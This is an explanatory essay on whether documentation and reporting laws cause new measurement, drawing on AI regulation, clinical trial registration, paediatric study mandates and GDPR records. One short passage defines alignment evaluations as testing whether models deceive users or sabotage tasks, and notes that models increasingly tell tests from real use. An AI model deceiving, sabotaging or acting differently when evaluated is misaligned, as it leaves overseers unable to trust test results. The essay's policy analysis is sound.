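# Do documentation requirements change what AI developers measure?

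## What the question means and what evidence could answer it

A documentation requirement is a rule that someone must write down, keep or publish specified information. Governments have imposed such rules on factories and drug companies for decades, and now impose them on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of how they assessed the most serious risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management in the industry was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

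A measurement requirement obliges someone to run a test or collect data. Lawmakers can write a documentation requirement in the hope that developers who don't have the required information will run tests or collect data to get it.

Suppose two developers publish identical tables showing how their models rate job applicants with different names. The first ran the test last year, kept the results internal, and published them when a documentation law took effect. The second had never run such a test and did so only because the required form had a line for it. Readers cannot distinguish the two cases from the tables, but the law led to a new measurement only in the second. Publishing existing results is still useful because buyers and researchers can now see them, but it cannot reveal a fault that nobody had looked for.

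### The documents and the tests

AI developers report their tests in several standard documents. A model card is a short structured document on a model's uses, training, test results and limits. A datasheet is a similar document for a dataset, covering how it was collected, what it contains and how others may use it. A system card is a longer report, including safety tests, that large developers publish with a new model. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does with the results. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

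An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance whether it deceives users or sabotages a task. It is called a first-party evaluation if the developer runs it and a third-party evaluation if someone else does. Either kind can give misleading results because, as Bengio and colleagues note, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

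### Three wordings of a duty

The mildest wording is "report what you have". American law on toxic emissions, in the U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* (2011), is close to a pure case. A factory above certain thresholds must file a form every year with the quantity of each listed chemical released into the environment. The owner may use data already gathered under other laws or, failing that, "reasonable estimates". The same paragraph expressly rules out any duty to monitor or measure beyond what other laws impose. A factory could therefore comply for years by producing new estimates, without installing a sensor or observing anything new.

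Parts of the EU's AI Act follow this pattern. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to document the testing process and "the results of its evaluation", which presupposes an evaluation but does not require one. *Annex XI* accepts a "known or estimated" figure for energy use, and a provider that does not know its consumption may base the figure on the computing resources it used. These requirements could become stricter, because Article 53 also empowers the Commission to set methods for measuring and calculating computing resources and energy.

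A stronger duty is to state whether you tested and, if not, why not. Medical researchers wrote one into CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for reporting clinical trials of AI tools. Item 19, in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, calls for the results of any analysis of the tool's errors and continues: "If no such analysis was planned or done, explain why not". An author can still satisfy the item with a one-sentence excuse but cannot leave the matter out, and some authors may find it easier to do the analysis than to explain its absence.

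How often they do either is uncertain. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) found that 77% of 65 trials met item 19, but it counted "not applicable" as meeting it. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found full compliance in only 27 of 74 trial reports, but it gave full credit only to reports that met every part of the item. Because the two reviews scored the item differently, their figures do not show a decline. In both reviews, most trial reports did not cite the checklist, so the figures are a poor guide to what a legal duty with the same wording would achieve.

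The most strongly worded requirements order developers to run a test. *Article 55* of the AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to "perform model evaluation", including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. *Recital 114* adds that providers should do this in particular before a model's first release. Older product law is more specific. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell 2012) gives two American examples: bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, and mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes. These rules don't require tests for heavier riders or for toxic smoke. Such a precise rule reliably leads companies to run the test it names, but gives them no reason to run related tests.

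### Five possible effects

A new rule may lead to new measurement, or only to the publication of existing results. It may also lead to pre-specification, in which an organisation states publicly, before it knows the results, what it will measure and how. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* presents SPIRIT-AI, the companion checklist for trial protocols, which calls for researchers to set out at this earlier stage their plans to identify and analyse errors, or justify having none. Pre-specification may not add any tests, but it makes it harder to run several and report only the most favourable result.

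Another possible effect is boilerplate, text that fills a required field without reporting a result. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on how employers responded to civil rights law helps explain why organisations produce it. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) asks why women and minorities remain underrepresented and tend to earn less even though virtually all American companies have antidiscrimination policies. Part of her answer is that the law is broad and ambiguous, so managers decide what compliance means in practice, and they often settle on policies and procedures that are largely symbolic. In symbolic compliance, an organisation adopts the visible forms that a law calls for without changing the practice the law aims at.

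Edelman also argues that judges come to accept the forms as proof, which matters for anyone drafting a vague duty. *When Organizations Rule*, by Edelman and colleagues, found that lawyers and judges tend to infer fair treatment from the mere presence of grievance procedures and similar structures. But courts sometimes reject such symbolic structures and hold the employer liable anyway, according to the podcast Talking About Organizations, which summarizes this research in *Organizations and Law*.

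Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, applied the idea to data protection, drawing on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and software vendors. The symbols it identifies include "toothless" audits as well as training sessions and paper trails. Because an audit is supposed to be a test, this makes it harder to separate paperwork from testing. Neither Edelman nor Waldman set out to count tests, however. Their work gives a reason to expect boilerplate when requirements are loosely worded, but doesn't establish how much to expect.

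Finally, a disclosure rule could reduce measurement. Polinsky and Shavell derive this result from a model in which firms do not know how harmful their products are but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Buyers lower their opinion of a silent firm's product, but only partly, because the firm may never have tested. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm must publish the bad result too. If π(h) is the firm's profit when buyers know the harm is h, the value of testing under mandatory disclosure is E[π(h)] − π(E[h]). This is the average profit across all possible test results, minus the profit the firm earns when nobody knows the harm and buyers assume it is average. The firm tests only if this value exceeds the cost of the test.

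In a hypothetical example, a test costs 3 and is equally likely to give a good or a bad result. Publishing a good result raises the firm's profit by 10, and publishing a bad one lowers it by 8. Before the cost of the test, a firm that can withhold a bad result expects to gain 5, so it tests, but a firm that must publish either result expects to gain only 1, so it does not. The effect is stronger in the full model because, under mandatory disclosure, buyers assume that a firm that publishes nothing did not test, and they penalize it less.

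This theoretical result depends on its assumptions. It disappears if firms must compensate customers for all harm regardless of fault, because buyers then have no reason to care about the risk. It would also disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing, but Polinsky and Shavell think regulators rarely know enough to do that. The firms in their model also cannot repair the product after a bad result, whereas an AI developer may test in order to fix problems. Less testing is also not always a loss. Shavell (1994) concluded in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable.

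### One hundred developers

These effects are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose 50 out of 100 developers run a certain test, and 20 of them publish the result. A law then requires publication, and 60 publish.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that publish a result | 20 | 60 |
| Developers that run the test | 50 | at least 60 |
| Developers that run the test, as far as an outsider can tell | at least 20 | at least 60 |

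The number of developers publishing results rose by 40, to 60. If 50 developers were already testing, the number that test rose by at least 10, because up to 50 of the 60 published results could come from developers that tested before. It could have risen by as much as 50 if the 40 developers that published nothing now test too.

An outsider who doesn't know the figure of 50 can conclude much less. It may be that 60 developers were testing all along and 40 of them did not publish their results at first, in which case the law produced no new measurement. It may also be that all 100 were testing and 40 have since stopped. Publication counts alone are consistent with any change in the number of developers testing, from a fall of 40 to a rise of 80.

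Even the figure of 10 is secure only if every published entry reports a real test. If 15 of the 60 entries are boilerplate, only 45 developers have demonstrably run a test. That is fewer than before the law, so the entries no longer prove that any new measurement took place.

The missing figure is the number of tests that developers ran but did not publish. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, included a question about this in the guide for their interviews with ten people, most of whom worked for AI developers or on evaluations. One interviewee at a for-profit company told them that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This is direct testimony that regulation can cause developers to run tests, but it comes from one anonymous person who spoke in general terms and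 named no particular test or law.

### Comparisons and what confounds them

Comparing reports from before and after a requirement takes effect is one way to look for its influence, but reporting changes for many reasons besides law. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers issued with new models, from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand it), on seven topics including bias, privacy and environmental cost. The average rose from 0.28 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, when Article 55 of the AI Act took effect. This is weak evidence that the Act raised the score, because the third quarter contained only 11 models and the average had also changed sharply without such a law, falling from 1.25 to 0.61 between the third and fourth quarters of 2022. The environmental score fell from 0.27 to 0.18 in 2025, although Annex XI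 explicitly covers energy use. That does not show a breach, since providers must give this documentation to the authorities on request but need not publish it. Politics also affects reporting, and one interviewee called bias "something we downplay" in the current climate.

Publication dates also don't show when a developer ran a test. Reuel and colleagues found that fairness results for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, became available a year and a half after its release, but OpenAI may have run the test earlier. Knowing the run dates would help a good deal, though a developer may have planned a test anyway, even if it ran the test after a law took effect.

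Comparing organisations that a rule covers with those it does not accounts for trends that affect everyone, but the two groups usually differ to begin with. Martindale and colleagues found median compliance of 100% in journals that required CONSORT-AI, against 90% elsewhere, but the first group contained only two trials. For the older, general CONSORT checklist, compliance was 92% in the 30 trials whose journals required it and 82% in the 35 whose journals did not. Trials in the journals that required this checklist also did better on the AI items, 86% against 79%, even though the checklist does not contain those items. Some of the gap therefore probably reflects which researchers publish in which journals. AI laws that apply only to developers above a certain size raise the same difficulty, because large developers can afford more testing with or without a law. The comparison can also hide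 a real effect if a small developer outside the law copies its larger competitors.

A third approach is to compare fields within the same form. Some require a new test, such as an error analysis, while others require only recall, such as the software's version number. If developers respond to a new rule by filling in the recall fields but leaving the test fields blank or vague, the rule has probably produced little beyond write-ups. But people also omit easy things. Martindale and colleagues found that only 20% of trials stated the algorithm's version, while 77% reported an error analysis. Ko and colleagues found the same order, with 23% for version and 36.5% for error analysis. A blank field may therefore mean that the work was hard to do, or that the authors did not think anyone would care.

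It is therefore safer to look at how each field changes after the rule takes effect than at how complete it is. A larger increase in completed test fields than in completed recall fields suggests new measurement, though developers may also have had more old test results than old paperwork. The evidence is clearest when the law specifies test details that no one had used before, like the 150-pound rider. A developer is unlikely to have an old result in that exact form, though it could have recalculated one from existing data.

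## Clinical trial registration and results reporting

Clinical trials provide one of the longest records of how a documentation requirement affects testing. In a trial, researchers give people a treatment under planned conditions, usually alongside a comparison group, and measure what happens. The sponsor is the company, university or agency that starts the trial and takes responsibility for it. In the United States, sponsors must enter many of their trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database run by the National Library of Medicine, and later post the results there.

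Journal editors and legislators introduced these rules largely because sponsors were hiding results. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2004 settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over suppressed trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research on drugs for depression, anxiety and psychosis. Companies had published nearly all the trials with positive results, but 80–90% of the others were either unpublished or misleadingly written up as successes.

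In all these cases someone had already run the trial, so the remedy was to publish the results rather than test more. But the rules also require sponsors to name in advance what they will measure, which could change how they test. The form was later extended to cover participants' race and ethnicity, which could have led sponsors to collect data they would otherwise have ignored.

### What goes into an entry, and when

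*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) lists what a sponsor must register: the study's purpose, design, locations and recruitment status, who may take part, and its primary and secondary outcomes. An outcome is something the researchers measure to judge the treatment, and the primary outcome is the main one they use to judge it. In a trial of magnesium for heart patients, for example, the primary outcome was death from any cause within 30 days.

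For trials the law covers, the entry is due within 21 days of the first participant's enrolment (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025, *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*). Summary results are due within 12 months of the "primary completion date", when researchers collect the last measurement for the primary outcome. The registry's staff review the mandatory fields, and anyone can see what a sponsor has changed since the first version.

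The results section covers how many participants went through each stage of the trial, what happened on each outcome, and any adverse events. The statute requires a table of values for every primary and secondary outcome in every group of participants, with "scientifically appropriate tests" of statistical significance (quoted in Dechartres, Bond and colleagues, 2016, *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov for completed superiority randomized controlled trials*). Sponsors therefore pre-specify their outcomes publicly and later have to report on each one. An AI developer could in principle register its tests in the same way.

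### From the journals' condition to the Final Rule

A 1997 statute created the registry, which opened in 2000, but it required registration only for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors went further from 2005, when its member journals began requiring authors to have registered a trial before enrolling participants. Registrations rose, though Zou and colleagues note that journals followed the policy voluntarily and could still publish unregistered trials. The policy also had little effect on companies that wanted to hide a result, because they had no need to publish it.

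In the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA), Congress extended the duty to trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), except the earliest safety studies. The Act applied to trials that began after September 27, 2007, and to older ones still running that December. Sponsors had to register these trials and, if the FDA had approved the product, post the results. The Act allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day.

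Sponsors and researchers then disagreed for years about which trials the Act covered. The Final Rule, a regulation in force from January 2017, settled the criteria and expanded the reporting duties. A sponsor whose product still awaits approval can apply for a delay. In February 2020 a federal court extended the reporting duty to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. The registry held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most are of kinds the law exempts, such as observational studies and trials of behavioural treatments.

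In effect, these rules require researchers to announce beforehand what they plan to measure in a trial and to report the results they obtain, but they don't require anyone to run a trial.

### Results that companies had kept to themselves

People who study disclosure usually don't know how many tests went unpublished. For drug trials they sometimes do, because the FDA releases its reviewers' assessments of the trials behind each approved drug, including trials the company never published. Zou and colleagues used these files to identify 142 efficacy trials that supported the approval of 37 neurological and psychiatric drugs between 2005 and 2014, then searched for each trial in the registry and in medical journals. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration, publication, and outcome reporting* (Phillips, Desai and colleagues, 2017) did the same for 183 trials of heart and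 diabetes drugs.

| | Trials | Registered | Results in registry | Published in a journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, before FDAAA | 101 | 64% | 10% | 90% |
| Zou and colleagues, after FDAAA | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Phillips and colleagues, before FDAAA | 105 | 70% | 28% | 89% |
| Phillips and colleagues, after FDAAA | 78 | 100% | 90% | 97% |

The FDA saw the results of every trial in the table, so the increases are increases in publication. Companies needed these trials to win approval and would presumably have run them without a registry. In the narrow sense, the law led companies to repackage results they already had.

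Trial reporting still improved after the Act. Zou and colleagues found that before the Act, a trial with a positive result was 1.52 times as likely to be published in a journal as one without. Afterwards, the two were equally likely to be published. Positive trials had also been 2.47 times as likely to be published without a misleading interpretation, and that ratio fell to 1.20, which is not a statistically significant difference. For example, one earlier paper claimed that two doses of the fibromyalgia drug milnacipran significantly improved pain, but the FDA's reviewers had found no significant effect on pain alone. Phillips and colleagues also compared published conclusions with the reviewers' and found that agreement rose from 84% to 97%.

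It is less clear how much of the improvement the Act caused. The registry began accepting summary results only in 2008, so sponsors of earlier trials could post them only in retrospect, which almost guaranteed a low starting figure. The journals' condition was also increasing registration over the same years. Sponsors of the later trials had few bad results to hide, since the FDA's reviewers judged only seven of the 78 that Phillips and colleagues examined to be negative or equivocal. Both samples also contain only trials of drugs that were approved, so they leave out products that failed altogether.

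*FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability of clinical trials* (Marin dos Santos and Atallah, 2015) looked at registered trials of five best-selling antibody drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 14% of the trials that ended before the FDAAA. For trials that ended afterwards, the figure was 36% where reporting was optional and 70% where it was compulsory. If the optional group shows what would have happened anyway, the legal duty accounts for about 34 of the 56 percentage points in the rise from 14% to 70%. This estimate is rough because trials covered by the law differ from other trials in location and often in sponsor.

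The same study found that many of the trials were poorly designed. Its measures of quality included whether researchers assigned patients at random and whether patients and doctors knew who received which treatment. A sponsor must describe these features in the registry, but a truthful description of a weak design satisfies the law.

### Compliance across all covered trials

Figures near 100% come from companies seeking or holding an approval from the agency that enforces the Act. Compliance is much lower among covered trials in general. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the whole registry and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due under the Final Rule by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 of them (40.9%) on time and 2,686 (63.8%) at any time. The on-time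 share stopped improving in July 2018, only months after the first deadlines.

After adjustment for other trial characteristics, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities had. The federal government's own trials had the lowest rate, at 31.4%. Experience mattered more than any other factor DeVito and colleagues examined. Sponsors with the most registered trials had 17 times the odds of ever reporting that sponsors with the fewest had.

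Lack of staff probably explains part of this. *Clinical trial registration and reporting* (Mayo-Wilson, Heyward and colleagues, 2018) surveyed American academic organisations just before they had to comply with the Final Rule. Only 43% had a policy on registration and 35% had one on reporting results. Among those that assigned staff to the work, the median was 0.08 of a full-time post, or about three hours a week. Only one organisation had ever penalised an investigator.

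Newer figures are somewhat better. In April 2025, an independent tracker listed results for 20,039 of 25,691 due trials, or 78%. Malički and colleagues describe these results as reported within a year, but the count probably includes late ones. An internal FDA analysis (FDA, 2026) found that 29.6% of studies very likely subject to the reporting requirement had no results in the registry. If that is right, at most about 70% can have reported on time. Delays are long even for the trials behind new drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* reports that the average time from a trial's completion to the posting of its results was 841 days in 2016 and 1,226 days in 2020, though some of these sponsors may have had permission to delay posting.

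The FDA has rarely gone beyond warnings. It first sends a "pre-notice" asking the sponsor to correct the problem, then may issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and only then considers a fine. DeVito and colleagues found no fines or other enforcement action under the Final Rule, and estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September 2019. Campaigners later petitioned the agency to use its powers. It agreed to make pre-notices public but declined to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021, as of April 2026. The FDA also sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on March 30, 2026. Its latest noncompliance letters went to two companies in October, according to *FDA issues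 noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, blamed reporting lapses on companies that suppress unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write about FDA law, think most lapses have more ordinary causes, such as missed deadlines, staff turnover, or a sponsor that no longer exists. The distinction matters to anyone drafting a similar law because a reminder may be enough for a sponsor that forgot, but one that is hiding a bad result will respond only to a penalty worse than disclosure.

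Counting posted results also overstates how much sponsors disclose. Dechartres and colleagues examined 2,823 completed late-stage trials with results in the registry that compared two groups to see whether one treatment was better. Half had neither an estimate of the treatment's effect nor a p-value, the usual measure of how easily chance could have produced the result. Among the 1,400 with at least one of these, 60% had a statistically significant main result. The researchers could calculate the missing figure for 929 of the rest, and only 37% of those were significant.

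They suspect that sponsors leave out the statistics when the results are disappointing. That is plausible, but the trials without statistics were also smaller, with a median of 156 participants against 270, and more often compared a new treatment with an existing one instead of a placebo. Both differences make a statistically significant result harder to find. About a third of the whole sample appeared to be outside the Act. The sponsors of the trials without statistics had the underlying data but left out an analysis, usually a simple one.

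### Choosing the outcome in advance

A trial can track dozens of outcomes, and researchers who choose the main one after seeing the data can often find a favorable result. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If a treatment has no effect on any of k independent outcomes, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for ten outcomes and 64% for twenty. Naming a single primary outcome beforehand lowers the probability of a false positive on the main result to 5%, even if the researchers take exactly the same measurements.

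Kaplan and Irvin looked for this effect in trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. They searched for all of its large trials (those with direct costs above $500,000 a year) of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, and found 55 with published main results. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were in the registry before publication.

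Registration is a plausible cause because 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, almost half the trials could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations and found little support for three of them. Comparisons had not become much tougher, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Publication bias is unlikely, because the institute's large trials are nearly always published. A shortage of good new drugs also seems unlikely, because most of the trials tested treatments that earlier research had supported. Kaplan and Irvin were less able to rule out improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave a new treatment less room to help. The institute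 had also become more closely involved in running its trials. They conclude that their data cannot show that registration caused the change.

Their own list of trials gives another reason for doubt. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened in 2000, so most of those investigators probably registered after enrolling participants but before publishing. If registration at the outset were what made positive results rare, these 18 trials should have found benefits more often than the seven that began later. But only one of the 18 found a benefit, as did one of the seven. Although these numbers are tiny, they suggest that if advance commitment did matter, it may have come from the institute's own protocols, with the public registry only recording commitments already made.

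Trial size may also be part of the explanation, because very large trials often show no significant benefit, whatever the registration rules. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that only 33 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome.

Phillips and colleagues found the opposite pattern in trials of approved heart and diabetes drugs. FDA reviewers judged 76% of the trials positive before the 2007 Act and 91% after it, even as registration rose from 70% to 100%. Registration therefore doesn't always lead to a lower share of positive results. This doesn't refute Kaplan and Irvin, since the sample contains only drugs that won approval, and companies tend to run trials they expect to succeed.

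Pre-specification also works only if researchers stick to what they specified. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 published trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. Fewer than half (147) had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended. In 46 of those 147 (31%), the published outcome differed from the registered one, a practice known as outcome switching. Mathieu and colleagues could assess the effect of the change in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

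The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, later tested whether leading medical journals would correct such switches. Its members checked 67 trials in five journals against their registry entries or protocols. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the registered primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without saying so. The team sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The journals' editors had endorsed rules against undisclosed outcome changes, so the problem was that nobody routinely compared papers with their registry entries.

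Researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome during a trial, such as a measuring method that turns out not to work, but they should declare the change. Late registration is a more basic problem, because an entry written after the data are in can't commit researchers to outcomes in advance. Malički and colleagues found that researchers had registered 64% of 1,091 trials with links to Californian universities by the month the trial started. The share rose from 52% for trials completed in 2014 to 71% for later ones. Only 8% of these trials were legally required to report results, so journals, funders and changing norms probably account for much of the rise.

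Without registration, though, neither Mathieu nor COMPare could have detected switched outcomes, because they would have had no dated entry to compare with the published paper. Whether registration changes researchers' behaviour depends on someone checking the entries, and on journals or regulators acting on the findings.

### Race and ethnicity, "if collected"

The Final Rule also added fields to the results form, including participants' race and ethnicity. Sponsors must report this information only if they collected it under the trial's protocol, the plan that sets out what researchers will do. A sponsor that did not collect it can comply by saying so. The clause is therefore a fairly clean test of whether a documentation requirement leads to new measurement when it does not demand any.

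*Race and ethnicity reporting for clinical trials in ClinicalTrials.gov and publications* (Fain et al., 2021) compared entries from before and after the rule and found that the share of trials reporting race or ethnicity rose from about 42% to about 91%. On its face, this is one of the largest effects any documentation requirement has had on a single data field.

Most of the early increase must have come from researchers reporting details they already collected. They normally record such details when a participant joins, following a protocol written earlier. According to DeVito and colleagues, 4,209 trials were due to report under the Final Rule by September 2019, and 3,326 of them (79%) had started before the rule took effect in January 2017. More than a third had started before 2015. The investigators in these earlier trials had largely decided what to ask participants before they had any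 duty to report the answers. The rule could still have prompted some of them to add the question midway, but that would not explain a jump of nearly 50 percentage points.

The large increase therefore suggests that many sponsors already had the data but had not posted them. Posting the data helps anyone who wants to know whether a drug's trials included people like their patients, but the increase is not evidence that researchers began collecting more data.

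Some sponsors planning trials after 2017 may have started collecting data on participants' race and ethnicity because the public form would otherwise show that they had not. One test would be to look only at trials that began after the rule and see whether the share of entries marked "not collected" fell from one starting year to the next. A rise in completed fields across all trials would not distinguish new data collection from fuller reporting of data that sponsors already collected. Even a fall in "not collected" could have another cause, because funders and the FDA were pressing for more diverse trials in the same years.

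### A law that orders studies

American drug law also requires companies to make certain measurements. Companies used to test most drugs only on adults, so doctors had to guess at doses for children. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 requires a company that seeks approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or way of taking a drug to study it in children. The FDA can waive this requirement, for example if the disease doesn't occur in childhood. It can also defer the studies until after it has approved the drug for adults, so that adults don't have to wait.

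These studies would often not exist without an order, so unlike registry entries, they count as new measurement. But deferral removes the company's main incentive to finish, since the drug is already on sale. *Completion Rate and Reporting of Mandatory Pediatric Postmarketing Studies Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (Hwang et al., 2019) followed 222 paediatric studies that the FDA had required after approvals between 2007 and 2014. By December 2017, companies had completed 75 of them, or 34%. The median time since approval was by then 6.8 years, a large part of the period when a new drug has no generic competition. The FDA can publish a letter to a company that misses its deadline, but the Act does not let it withdraw the drug's approval for that reason.

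Studies that the FDA orders after approval for other purposes have a mixed record. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reports that hundreds are behind schedule. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes research that found companies had completed such studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them and had published most of the results. Both can be true, because a study that is behind schedule may still be finished. In the meantime, doctors have to treat patients without its results.

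The paediatric studies gave doctors more information on drug labels. Hwang and colleagues checked the labels for the 114 new drugs and new uses that the 222 studies applied to. At approval, 18 labels had some information on safety, effectiveness or dosing in children. By the end of the follow-up, 47 did, and the other 67 still had none.

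## Records of data processing under the GDPR

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's main data-protection law. Article 30 requires organisations to keep a written record of what they do with personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. This requirement has applied since May 2018 and covers far more organisations than the rules on clinical trials. Organisations must show the record to a regulator on request but need not publish it. The maximum fine for not keeping one is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

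Before the GDPR, a 1995 law generally required organisations to notify the regulator of their data processing. According to the GDPR's preamble, lawmakers dropped this duty because it was costly and did not always improve protection. They replaced it with a record that each organisation keeps for itself. *Records of Processing Activities (Article 30 GDPR)*, a guide by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, describes this record as the GDPR's central documentation instrument.

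### What the record contains

The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, such as a cloud host, which handles data on a controller's behalf. Both must keep records, but the controller's must include more information. A hypothetical travel company with 400 employees trains a language model on old customer messages to draft replies for its support staff. Its entry for this activity might look like this.

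| What Article 30 requires | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Names and contact details of the controller and any data protection officer | The company's address and the officer's email |
| Purposes | Training a model that drafts replies to customers |
| Categories of people and of personal data | Customers and their travelling companions; names, contact details, bookings and message text, which sometimes mentions health |
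| Categories of recipients | A cloud host and a contractor that labels messages |
| Transfers outside the EU and, in some cases, the safeguards for them | Labelling contractor in India, under standard contract clauses |
| Planned time limits for erasure, where possible | Messages after 24 months, training copies after 12 |
| General description of security measures, where possible | Encryption, restricted access, names removed before labelling |

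None of these headings requires a test result, so the company could complete every line without checking whether its model repeats one customer's details to another. Carlini and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names and phone numbers.

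Of the headings in the Article 30 record, the one on security comes closest to requiring a test. Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations, where appropriate, to have a process for regularly testing whether their security measures work, but the record needs only a general description of those measures. The travel company can truthfully write "names removed before labelling" even if nobody has counted how many names the software misses.

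### The inventory as a measurement

Completing the entry honestly still takes some investigation. CNIL, France's data-protection regulator, describes the record in *Record of processing activities* as an inventory that must "reflect the reality" of an organisation's processing. At the travel company, the data protection officer would have to ask the support team where it stores messages and the engineers where they got their training data. Suppose the engineers had copied the messages into an analytics database two years earlier, and one of them had sent another copy to the contractor. The support system erases messages after 24 months, but nobody set a time limit for the two copies. The officer would have to discover this to fill in the line on erasure.

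If nobody would otherwise have looked, that discovery is a new measurement, though of the company's data holdings, not its model's behaviour. It can have practical consequences, because a company can't erase or protect a copy it has forgotten. A company that already had a good inventory of its data would learn nothing and would only be repackaging that inventory.

The law does not specify how thorough the search must be. Since the record lists categories of data, the officer need not count the messages or open a sample of them. Someone in a hurry could write the entry from memory or adapt a template, and it would look much the same. Companies also need this knowledge to comply with other parts of the GDPR, which require them to tell customers why they use their data, who receives it and how long they keep it, and to give people a copy of their own data on request. A company might therefore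 make an inventory even if Article 30 did not exist.

AI developers also face the question of whether a trained model belongs in the inventory as a holding of personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of obtaining that data from it is insignificant. It said regulators should judge this case by case, and it listed tests of how well the model resists attempts to extract training data among the relevant evidence. A developer therefore has a reason to run such tests if it wants to treat its model as anonymous, but it can skip them if it accepts that the model contains personal data and says so in the record.

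### Assessing risk before processing starts

Article 35 goes further than record-keeping and requires the controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In the assessment, the controller must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned and set out measures to reduce them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the controller must consult the regulator before starting.

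The travel company would probably need a data protection impact assessment. Guidelines from the EU's regulators list nine warning signs, and two are usually enough to require one. The company's plan shows at least two, large-scale processing and an innovative use of technology. The company would then have to consider the risk that its model leaks customers' details. It might try to extract messages from the model and count the successful attempts, or its lawyer might rate the risk "low" after talking to the engineers. Article 35 requires an assessment but does not say it must be based on a test.

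There is little research on how well organisations do this, partly because they do not have to publish their assessments. *Privacy impact assessments in the wild* (Iwaya et al., 2024) reviewed 45 studies of such assessments, including assessments made under other laws. It found contradictory results, weaknesses in the studies' methods and little evidence that the assessments work.

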